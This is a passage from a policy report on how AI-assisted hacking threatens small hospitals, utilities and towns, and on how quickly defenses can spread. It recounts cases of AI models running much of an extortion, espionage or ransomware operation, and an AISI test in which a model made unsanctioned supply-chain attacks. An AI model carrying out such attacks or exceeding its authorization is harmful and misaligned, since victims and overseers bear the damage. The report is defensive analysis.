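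There is little independent evidence that AI makes these services more effective. Suppliers mostly offer individual examples. Anthropic, for instance, says Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A good study would measure break-ins at small organizations before and after their provider adopted AI, and over the same period at similar organizations whose provider did not. Nobody seems to have published one. Comparing clients with non-clients would be misleading, because organizations that pay for monitoring have more money and notice more of the attacks they suffer.

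Littleton shows that hiring a provider doesn't guarantee a patched firewall. The worst failures happen when attackers break into the provider itself. In August 2019, ransomware hit 22 local governments in Texas on the same morning. The attackers had broken into a company that managed computers for many of them, then used its remote access to reach its clients. None is known to have paid the $2.5 million ransom. In July 2021, a gang used flaws in Kaseya's remote-management software to attack dozens of providers and, through them, up to 1,500 businesses.

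Suppose 100 clinics each have a 5 percent chance of a serious break-in every year, so that five suffer one in an average year. A shared provider cuts each clinic's own risk to 2 percent but adds a 1 percent chance each year that attackers get into the provider and hit all 100. The average falls from five break-ins to about three, but all the clinics could now be hit at once, and if they are in the same region, patients would have nowhere nearby to go. Health systems could limit this risk by making sure that neighboring hospitals don't all use the same provider.

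A provider's AI also needs broad access to its clients' networks. If the AI were misaligned, it would already be inside hundreds of those networks, with permission to make changes. No such case is known, but the risk is a reason for providers to limit what the AI can do without approval, even though each limit slows the defense.

### Public and volunteer programs

So far, the US federal government has helped small institutions mainly by connecting them with companies that will assist them. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the secretary of homeland security to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local governments, utilities and hospitals, according to Jenkins (2026). ASPR presents its work for hospitals as part of implementing the order. It offers guidance and a free toolkit that hospitals can use to find where they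 fall short of HHS's performance goals, but they have to close those gaps themselves.

The White House's cyber office has also started two regional pilots in which technology companies provide free services. The first is for water utilities in Texas, and the second, Project Lifeline 250, is for rural hospitals in South Carolina. The companies in South Carolina include Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler, according to Starks. Project Lifeline 250 is also supposed to supply backup equipment so that hospitals can keep treating patients after an attack. This equipment could be the most valuable part of the project because it would help even if the other defenses failed.

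Lifeline 250 began on October 26, 2026, and runs for six months. Greenville Business Magazine's *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program* (2026) names one participating hospital, in Newberry. The project will also evaluate tools for use nationwide, according to Muoio (2026) in *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*. In *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, Geller (2026) also expects the project to provide lessons for the rest of the country.

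The only evidence so far is that the two pilots have started. A useful evaluation would record how many machines each hospital had at the start, how many had known flaws, and both numbers six months after the companies left. The last measurement matters most because if the free services end in April and nobody renews them, a hospital could go back to where it was, with new software that no one knows how to run. Both pilots have also been in Republican-led states, which makes it harder to know how well they would work under other state programs.

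Microsoft's own program for rural hospitals has run for longer. Since June 2024 it has offered free security assessments and training, along with discounts of up to 75 percent on security products for small independent hospitals. Microsoft said more than 550 hospitals had taken part by early 2025. That is a large number for a voluntary program, perhaps a quarter or more of the country's rural hospitals, but a hospital can take part without fixing any of the problems its assessment finds.

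Volunteers could provide some of the missing labor. Cleaveland describes university clinics where students help local organizations, state volunteer corps in Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio, and a program in Indiana that has reached towns, schools and libraries in most of the state's counties. Several states, including Arizona, Texas and Oregon, have regional security centers that give public bodies free, continuing support. Cleaveland proposes expanding these programs as Project Kaleidoscope, in which shared centers would get early access to defensive AI models and send people to help organizations that can't use the models themselves.

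Project Kaleidoscope is only a proposal, and Cleaveland chairs the association of university clinics that it would help to fund. The best evidence for it is a study by the Cyber Readiness Institute, a nonprofit, which found that water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security program as those working alone. That could mean a rise from 30 percent to 90 percent or from 5 percent to 15 percent, and a utility that finishes a program may still be unable to resist an attack. The result still fits what else is known about small utilities, which often benefit more from regular contact with a person than from another guide.

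More money can't fully remove the limits of volunteer help. In one semester, a student can help a town list its machines and turn on multi-factor login. But the student will graduate, and the town probably shouldn't give a series of students the ability to shut down its water controls. Volunteer programs seem best suited to one-time jobs and to finding the towns that should have a provider or hosted software.

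### When a tool adds to the work

A common objection to these offers is that small institutions already have more known flaws than they can fix. Axios reports that state and local governments probably won't have the staff or money to repair everything that tools like Mythos find, and that some aren't asking for access for that reason. Chris Grove of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that adding AI to bad security leaves an organization with "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve." Better-equipped organizations may struggle too. In a joint report covered by CyberScoop, three security groups expect attackers with AI to overwhelm organizations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

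A simple calculation supports Grove. Suppose a scanner gives a town 200 findings, and each takes half an hour to check. An employee who works 20 hours a week would need five weeks to check them all, before making any repairs. If the scanner rated severity as Claude did in Garrity's comparison, it would mark 183 of them as serious, while the software's maintainers might mark about 103. A longer list wouldn't help the employee, and could do harm if checking it delayed more important work, such as taking the pump controller off the internet.

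Small institutions don't have to find or fix most security flaws themselves. When a supplier repairs its software and the update installs itself, the institution's staff do almost nothing. This works well for operating systems and browsers. But according to Chris Goettl's figures, many of the flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 were in remote-management tools and equipment at the edge of the network. Someone often has to plan updates to these systems and check that they worked.

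A managed provider can do that job for an institution that can pay, and a state can pay for those that can't. The objection is therefore strongest against handing out model access and scanners on their own, and much weaker against a service that finds a clinic's unpatched firewall, patches it and calls the clinic only if something stops working.

Medical devices and old controllers remain a problem. A supplier can't send an automatic update to a scanner it stopped supporting in 2020, and a service provider can do little more than filter the network traffic that reaches it. A longer list of flaws may still be useful for these machines if it helps a hospital decide which to replace first.

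## How quickly AI-assisted attackers reach weak targets

A hospital that has to decide which flaw to fix first would like to know how soon someone will use it. The usual measure is *time-to-exploit*, the date of the first observed attack minus the date of the patch. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has calculated the average for several years:

| Year | Average time-to-exploit |
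|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the rest come from its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative average doesn't show that patching is pointless. Lammerts (2025), who works for a security company, writes in *Understanding the new negative time-to-exploit* that defenders have already lost the race between patches and exploits, but the figures don't support a claim that strong.

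### What a negative average means

Mandiant's average covers only flaws that attackers were seen using: 138 disclosed in 2023 and 112 disclosed in 2024. It excludes tens of thousands of others.

A few very early attacks can also pull an average down sharply. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, eight of them 10 days after the patch and two 75 days before it. The average is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. But a clinic that installed every patch within a week would have fixed eight of the ten flaws before attackers used them.

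Late attacks can also raise the average. In 2023, attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws before a patch existed, yet the average was still five days after the patch. Attackers were therefore already usually ahead of the patch for the flaws they chose to exploit, so the average's fall below zero in 2024 did not mark a turning point.

StackHawk (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security testing, defends a public tracker that also shows a negative average. The post argues that most attacks must now come before disclosure, because the tracker drops extreme values before averaging. This doesn't quite follow, because dropping the highest and lowest values from the ten flaws above still gives a slightly negative average (−0.6 days), even though seven of the remaining eight attacks came after the patch. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that one such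 tracker's 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits are a tiny fraction of all flaws.

Recent years also look worse than they are, because the later attacks haven't happened yet. If attackers use one flaw 10 days before its patch and another 20 days after, the true average is five days after the patch, but anyone who calculates it between the two attacks gets 10 days before. StackHawk mentions this bias but wrongly says it can only pull an average toward zero. In this example, it moves the average further from zero. The bias probably affects Mandiant's 2025 estimate too, though nobody has said by how much.

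The first attack on a town matters more to it than the first attack anywhere. In 2025, at least two groups were exploiting flaws in SharePoint Server, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed. Three more groups began exploiting them after Microsoft released patches in late July, Help Net Security reports. Time-to-exploit for SharePoint is therefore negative, but a town that patched within the first few days might still have escaped the three later groups.

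There are separate figures for flaws that attackers first used after the patch came out. According to Google data that StackHawk cites, the first attack came within a day for 12 percent of them, within a week for 29 percent and within a month for 56 percent. A clinic that always patched within a week would have beaten the first attack on 71 percent of these flaws, and one that always took a month, on 44 percent. (The percentages fit the 41 such flaws from 2023 exactly, so they probably rest on a small sample.)

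AI can't explain most of the fall in Mandiant's averages, because they had already dropped from 63 days to five by 2023, when AI models were poor at hacking. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant writes that it doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority (Kutscher, 2026). Attackers also didn't clearly find more flaws before they were patched. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 such cases in 2025, within the recent range of 60 to 100 a year.

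### What AI can do in tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. One of its tests groups tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do 16-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can do at that reliability doubles every 4.7 months, or grows almost sixfold a year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. AISI couldn't say by how much, because Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six of the longest tasks, and the test had no harder ones.

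AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and would take an expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

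Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and there was no security team to notice the attack. The missing security team would seriously limit what the test shows about banks, but the test may be fairly realistic for clinics, because a clinic whose only IT employee works 20 hours a week is also unwatched most of the time.

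The models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that include finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14 and 17 percent in the three lower categories. (Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels may not mean much.)

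Attackers rarely need an unknown flaw to break into small institutions, because old ones still work there. The price of turning a published flaw into an exploit matters more, and it is already very low. In 2025 a university team built CVE-GENIE, a system that did this for 428 of 841 recently published flaws at an average cost of $2.77. Prices have kept falling for comparable work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably.

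These figures leave out finding victims, staying hidden and collecting the money, which a criminal also has to do. But for the technical part of an attack, the $50 in the earlier clinic example now looks realistic or even high.

### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Attackers have used AI for whole operations since at least the summer of 2025. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed that August. A criminal ran the operation and used Claude to explore networks, break in and collect passwords. Claude also chose which data to steal and how much money to demand, and it wrote the extortion messages. Anthropic counted at least 17 victims, including health care organizations, emergency services and government bodies, so institutions like those in this report were among the early victims of AI-assisted crime.

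Later in 2025, Anthropic disclosed a more automated case, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude for espionage. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* repeats this figure. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. The group went after about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into only a few. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so someone had to check its results. These were strong targets, which suggests that spies using AI still choose targets for the secrets they hold.

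In February 2026, Amazon's security staff described Russian-speaking criminals with modest skills who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. AI helped them plan the attacks, write their tools and try a great many targets. They got in through login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected only with weak passwords, so they didn't need a flaw in the firewalls. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

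By July 2026 there was an attack with even less human involvement. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) covers a case that the security company Sysdig named JadePuffer. Sysdig says an AI agent planned and carried out the whole attack without human direction, though somebody presumably still set the agent up and stood to collect the ransom. In November, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the 3AM ransomware group had used automated AI attacks against schools, which tend to have small budgets and old machines, as towns do.

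It is hard to tell from such cases how common AI-run attacks are, because AI companies can report only what people do with their own models, and victims often can't tell whether a person or a program broke in. *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (CBS News, 2026) gives a much larger number, but "linked" could mean anything from an AI that breaks in by itself to a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a ransom note. The number is therefore little help in judging how fast attacks happen or who gets hit.

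If AI were already helping attackers reach many more targets, total attacks should be rising. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of September 2026, software makers were releasing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. No such rise in exploitation had been observed by early November either, when the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" within months, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Officials have reasons to warn early, and criminals may need time to change how they work, but this is the second year in which a surge has been described as imminent.

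In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said AI was already making intrusions more efficient, especially against critical systems built on legacy technology, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026). RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects attackers to use AI at scale against known flaws in legacy technology by 2028.

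A person intended the attack in every criminal and espionage case above. AI systems have also attacked real outside targets during security tests without being told to, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) notes. Martin wrote in a September article that most of the models that reached real systems in that summer's tests got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

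### How long restricted abilities stay restricted

Access controls like those on Mythos don't work for *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. Their developers can't see how people use them or take them back, and users can remove their safeguards. So defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best restricted ones.

In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On cyber ranges, where a model has to sustain a long attack, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it has few of them.

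An open-weight model soon repeated the big jump that Mythos Preview had made, although AISI had warned that open-weight models might not be able to. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with Anthropic's strongest release of June 2026. The two did about equally well on three new ranges, and neither finished the hardest one. Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 came out and seven months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations.

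If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, people will be able to download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. This estimate is extrapolated from a handful of models, and the gap varies by skill. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, far behind the leading American models at writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attempt.

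Chrome is some of the best-defended software in the world, though, and much harder to attack than a pump controller with the password 1111. Open-weight models have been capable enough to attack the weakest targets for some time, so their lag behind the newest models may hardly matter there. Restrictions on the newest models probably do more to protect organizations that have already fixed their old flaws.

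Attackers also don't have to wait for an open-weight model if they can get past the safeguards on a restricted one. In both of Anthropic's 2025 cases, the attackers used Claude, and the company stopped them only after they had broken into several organizations. The 4 to 7 months are therefore closer to an upper limit on the time defenders have than to a guaranteed minimum.

### The case that basic security is enough

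The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which runs MS-ISAC, thinks people are overreacting. Its May 2026 webinar, *The Myth of Mythos*, argued that AI finds vulnerabilities faster but doesn't fundamentally change the problem. It said that most of the flaws AI finds belong to known classes, attackers face real constraints, and organizations that do the basics well remain resilient.

A class of flaw is a type of mistake, such as writing past the end of a program's memory or forgetting to check whether a user has logged in. Security staff have dealt with these mistakes for decades, and many of their protections, including separate networks, working backups and multi-factor login, don't depend on knowing the particular flaw. For example, a firewall that keeps outsiders from connecting to a billing server also keeps them from directly using any flaw in the server, no matter how many there are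 or whether a person or an AI found them.

Attackers also face constraints. Every step inside a network risks setting off an alarm, and criminals still have to get paid. AI makes some of this work easier but doesn't eliminate it.

Other specialists agree with much of this. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, says in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* that models were already good at finding bugs before Mythos, so a company without access to the newest one can start with a cheaper model. Morgan Adamski of the consulting firm PwC recommends focusing on the fundamentals either way. Axios also cites Verizon's finding that only about a quarter of attacks on organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a vulnerability, so finding flaws faster would do little to change the other three-quarters. Even the NCSC, which is far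 more alarmed than CIS, says the danger has grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because people have tolerated old flaws for too long.

The attacks of the past three years also support CIS's position, because preventing them would not have required an AI model. Aliquippa needed a new password, Change Healthcare needed multi-factor login, and the 600 firewalls in Amazon's report needed both.

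However, Verizon's breach data and Mandiant's figures both predate Mythos and the surge of AI-found flaws that began in 2026. They show that basic security worked against the attackers of that time, who mostly didn't have an AI that could take over a network by itself. But in the newest tests, two models got through Zero Energy's security controls, which many small institutions lack, without a planted flaw to exploit. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the test doesn't show whether monitoring, another basic measure, would have stopped them.

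Speed is the other difficulty. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result still consists of basics, but it wants organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Everyone understands that measure, but Verizon's remediation times show that hardly any organizations patch that quickly. Dave Chismon of the NCSC also argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Martin reports. An attacker can let an AI crash a server and try the next one, while a hospital has to consider how a crash would affect patients.

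CIS seems right that small institutions should start with passwords, exposed equipment and multi-factor login, and that they don't need Mythos for this. It is much less clear that these steps will be enough against attackers who can use the best models of 2026 without restrictions. Even if they are, towns that haven't taken them will remain exposed.

There is good evidence that AI can carry out a complete attack cheaply, and that people have used it against hospitals, governments and schools. There is much less evidence that AI-assisted attackers reach these targets before defenses do. That evidence consists mainly of Amazon's case, test results and official forecasts, while counts of actual attacks haven't changed much. Verizon's 2027 report, if it follows the usual schedule, will be the first in the series to cover several months after Mythos's release.

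## Whether adoption can outpace attackers

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again among the last holdouts. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularized this S-shaped curve in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), and the marketing professor Frank Bass published an equation for it in 1969. Such a curve gives a rough estimate of how many hospitals or towns will still lack a defense when attackers gain a new ability.

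### A model of the race

The simplest S-shaped curve is the *logistic* curve:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here F(t) is the share of organizations that have the defense after t years, m is the year when half of them have it, and k sets the speed of adoption. Adoption takes 4.39/k years to rise from 10 percent to 90 percent. Defenders have a head start of L years before attackers gain the ability. When it ends, N × (1 − F(L)) of the N organizations are still exposed.

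Suppose 10 percent of 6,000 hospitals have the defense at the start, and attacks begin one year later. If adoption takes six years to go from 10 to 90 percent, k is 0.73 per year and the midpoint comes after three years. About 19 percent of the hospitals have the defense when the attacks begin, leaving about 4,900 exposed. If that increase takes only one year, 600 are exposed.

| Hospitals still exposed, out of 6,000 | Head start of 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
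|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes 6 years | 5,200 | 4,900 | 4,100 |
| Adoption takes 3 years | 4,900 | 4,100 | 1,900 |
| Adoption takes 1 year | 3,000 | 600 | 8 |

Some numbers appear twice because the number exposed depends only on the ratio of the head start, L, to the time adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent, T. Out of a total of N, the number exposed is N / (1 + 81^(L/T)/9), so doubling the head start helps exactly as much as halving the adoption time.

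In practice, adoption time matters more than the length of the head start because it varies much more. The British AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so a one-year head start looks generous. With a head start of 4 to 7 months, a defense that spread in one year would still leave roughly 2,500 to 4,100 hospitals exposed, and one that spread in six years would leave 5,100 to 5,300. Nobody has a realistic plan for extending the head start to several years, but adoption times for past defenses have ranged from months to more than a decade.

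Having more hospitals protected at the start also helps. If 20 percent of the hospitals had the defense at the start and adoption ran at the six-year speed, about 3,900 would be exposed after a year, slightly fewer than if the head start were doubled. So there is a good case for installing ordinary protections before anyone knows what the next AI model can do.

The model treats each hospital as either protected or exposed, but most real hospitals are partly protected. How much partial protection helps depends on how the defenses are arranged. If a hospital has three separate ways in, each with a 90 percent chance of being closed, the chance that all three are closed is only 73 percent. But if an intruder must get past three defenses in a row, each of which stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight succeeds. The same hospital can be in both situations. *The Impact of AI on the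 Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists both ideas among the field's standard arguments: attackers need only one success, and attackers must penetrate every defense.

The model also gives every hospital equal weight. The first to adopt are probably large, so the protected 10 percent might treat far more than 10 percent of patients, while those still exposed might be the least able to recover. An exposed hospital also won't necessarily be attacked, because attackers don't all gain an ability on the same day and a ransomware gang still has to negotiate with each victim.

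The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that everyone eventually adopts the defense and that the defense keeps working. A tool that stops attacks using the AI models of 2026 may not stop attacks using those of 2027, and adoption would then have to start over. A monitoring service that its provider keeps up to date would handle this better than a product that each hospital has to replace.

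### What it took to get hospitals off paper

The US government has already tried to make hospitals adopt electronic health records faster, and researchers have measured the result. These records replace paper charts with a computer system for notes, medications and test results. Only 9.4 percent of nonfederal US hospitals had such a system in 2008, according to *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which compares China with the United States.

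In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which offered hospitals money to use electronic records for a list of required tasks, a standard called "meaningful use." The act also penalized health care providers that stayed out and created 62 regional centers to help with adoption, funded with $657 million in 2010, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports that 98 percent of hospitals eventually took part and received $21.8 billion.

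A program like this can look successful merely because hospitals were going to buy computers anyway. To check, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha (2017) compared hospitals that could get the money with hospitals that couldn't. Only short-term acute care hospitals were eligible. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the numbers:

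| Yearly gain in adoption, percentage points | Before payments (2008–2010) | During payments (2011–2015) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,268 eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| 851 ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, but by 7.8 points a year more among the eligible hospitals. Adler-Milstein attributes that difference to HITECH.

This holds only if both groups would have sped up by the same amount without the money. They might not have, because adoption on an S-shaped curve naturally accelerates after the first 10 or 15 percent. The eligible hospitals were just reaching that stage when the payments began, while the ineligible ones had barely started.

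The logistic curve offers a rough check on how fast adoption would have grown without the program. Starting from 9.4 percent in 2008 and growing by 3.2 points a year until 2010, the curve would have gained about 6 points a year from 2011 to 2015. Adler-Milstein and Jha's comparison implies a similar 6.4 points (14.2 minus 7.8). By either estimate, the program more than doubled the speed of adoption.

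In terms of the model, the early trend would have taken about 15 years to get from 10 to 90 percent. The curve that Liang and colleagues fitted to the actual data takes about seven. (The real figure is a little uncertain, because the official definition of adoption changed in 2014, as *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* notes.)

Seven years is fast for hospitals but far too slow when attackers can catch up in months. If an AI defense spread at the rate electronic records first did, about 5,200 of the 6,000 hospitals would still be exposed after a year, compared with about 5,000 at the rate HITECH achieved. Congress passed the act in 2009 but the payment period began in 2011, so a one-year head start would have run out before the first payment.

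HITECH's $21 billion comes to about $5 million per eligible hospital, more than twenty times what the Warner and Wyden bill would provide. If HITECH raised adoption by an extra 7.8 percentage points a year for five years, about 1,700 hospitals had electronic records by 2015 that otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of roughly $13 million each. That estimate is crude because much of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted electronic records anyway, and those hospitals may have gotten better systems with it.

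Small hospitals came later than large ones. Liang and colleagues used Bass's equation, in which the share of remaining hospitals that adopt each year is

p + q × F

where p measures outside influence, such as payments, and q measures how much hospitals copy others that have already adopted. For large hospitals they estimated a p of 0.07 and a q of 0.45, and for small ones a p of 0.02 and a q of 0.63. So at the very start about 7 percent of large hospitals a year would adopt without an example to follow, compared with 2 percent of small ones, but the small ones were quicker to follow once others had gone first. On these curves, small hospitals reached 50 percent about a year and a half after large ones. By 2015 the gap was modest, 81 percent to 89 percent.

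A year and a half's delay in adopting a defense against AI-assisted attacks could outlast defenders' entire head start over attackers, though the same delay hardly matters when hospitals are buying record systems over a decade. If small hospitals mostly learn from other hospitals, persuading the first few in a region to adopt a defense may speed adoption more than publishing another national guide.

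*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports criticism of HITECH as a "check the box" program that rewarded required processes and failed to spread more advanced functions. *Pre-pandemic assessment* found that in 2019, 73 percent of small hospitals had a basic system and 50 percent a comprehensive one, compared with 95 and 84 percent of large hospitals, so the gap was wider for comprehensive systems. (The 73 percent is lower than the 81 percent for 2015, probably because the two counts don't cover the same hospitals.) A security program that paid hospitals for owning an AI intrusion detector might likewise lead many to install one without having staff respond to its alarms. Paying for results, such as fewer exposed machines at the end of the year, would be harder to administer but probably worth the effort.

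Hospitals that couldn't get HITECH funding fell behind in adopting electronic health records. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein said there was reason to think the program should have covered all hospitals, though the budget was fixed and someone had to choose which ones to fund. If a security program left some hospitals out, attackers could also use them to reach the others, since hospitals exchange data.

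The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* suggests that the act could be a model for other valuable technologies. Parts of the act fit AI defense well. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, argues that small utilities, schools and local governments need tested tools, instructions for installing them and public support. HITECH's certification of record systems and its regional centers were rough equivalents. But doctors and nurses use a record system every day, so a hospital notices if it doesn't work, whereas the hospital can go years without finding out whether its intrusion detector works.

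### Defenses that spread from the center

A defense can spread quickly when users don't have to adopt it themselves. In October 2021, Google began turning on 2-Step Verification, its form of multi-factor login, for people who hadn't asked for it. Within about four months, it had enrolled more than 150 million of them, according to TechTarget's *Google*. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports 50 percent fewer compromised accounts as a result.

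Google doesn't describe a comparison group, so the 50 percent figure is less solid than the evidence on HITECH. Google's task was also easier than most, because it controlled the login page and many people could complete the second step by tapping a phone they already owned. A hospital's twenty-year-old billing program may have no setting for a second step.

Web encryption is often a better comparison, because millions of separate website owners had to act. The encryption, known as HTTPS, keeps others on the network from reading or altering what passes between a site and a visitor. It requires a certificate that proves the site's identity. In 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving certificates away and letting software request and renew them automatically. Its founders wanted close to 100 percent of the web encrypted within about five years, which Let's Encrypt (2025) called "basically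 the fastest amount of time" that seemed possible. They hoped to avoid the many years of slow adoption that two other internet upgrades, IPv6 and DNSSEC, had gone through.

Most web browsing became encrypted within about five years. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted page visits in Google's Chrome browser rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, depending on the type of computer. Worldwide data from the Firefox browser show a slower rise, from below 30 percent to around 80 percent in about five years, with little change since. Let's Encrypt (2025) credits automation for its growth and says that website-building companies such as Squarespace and Shopify contributed a lot by adopting the service. A small business that used one of these companies could get encryption without knowing what a certificate was.

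On the logistic curve, though, these gains correspond to an adoption time of about four to seven years in Chrome and ten in Firefox. This is not clearly faster than HITECH, and the figures probably overstate the speed of adoption because they count page visits, most of which go to a few popular sites. Although the change was free, automatic and nearly invisible, it still took years because each site's owner or hosting company had to act. The main difference from HITECH was that the web did it without $21 billion in federal payments.

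Adoption can take years even under a government order, because each hospital still has to install a system. China's government pushed its hospitals to adopt electronic records through dozens of national policies and, for public hospitals, performance reviews that counted adoption. Liang and colleagues report that adoption rose from 18.6 percent in 2007 to 85.3 percent in 2018, which matches an adoption time of about 15 years.

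The table shows what would happen to the 6,000 hospitals if an AI defense spread as fast as each of these technologies did, starting from 10 percent:

| If the defense spread like | Time from 10% to 90% | Exposed after 6 months | Exposed after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital records, on the trend before payments | 15 years | 5,300 | 5,200 |
| Web encryption worldwide, in Firefox | 10 years | 5,300 | 5,100 |
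| US hospital records, with payments | 7 years | 5,200 | 5,000 |
| Web encryption in Chrome | 4–7 years | 5,000–5,200 | 4,500–5,000 |
| Google's default 2-Step Verification | 4 months | about 70 | almost none |

Adoption outpaces attackers only in the last row, where it does so easily. The other rows hardly differ after six months, although one of them cost $21 billion more than the trend it improved on. If the head start is short, making a slow route somewhat faster therefore achieves little. Most of the gain comes from moving a defense to a route where a supplier can switch it on, such as automatic updates, hosted software, or a managed provider that already has access to its clients' machines.

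That route protects only some of the ways attackers can get into a hospital's network. It works for browsers and hosted email, but less reliably for remote-management tools and equipment at the edge of the network. Old scanners and pump controllers still get the defense slowly, if they get it at all.

Changes made centrally also leave some systems behind. The encrypted share of web visits stopped rising around 2020, with a few percent still unencrypted. Many of these visits are to private addresses inside a home or office, where certificates are hard to get. Thompson and colleagues write that many of the organizations responsible for the rest wouldn't find the change especially hard but hadn't given it attention. They point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit. Google therefore planned to have Chrome ask users' permission by default before opening an unencrypted public site,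 starting in October 2026. By then the encryption campaign would have run for 11 years, more than half of them spent on the last few percent of visits.

### Making use of the time before attackers catch up

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and those anyone can get an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands forever, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly after someone first reaches it. Controls on the largest computing clusters might work for a while, but they would have to become more and more intrusive as the same ability came to run on a gaming computer.

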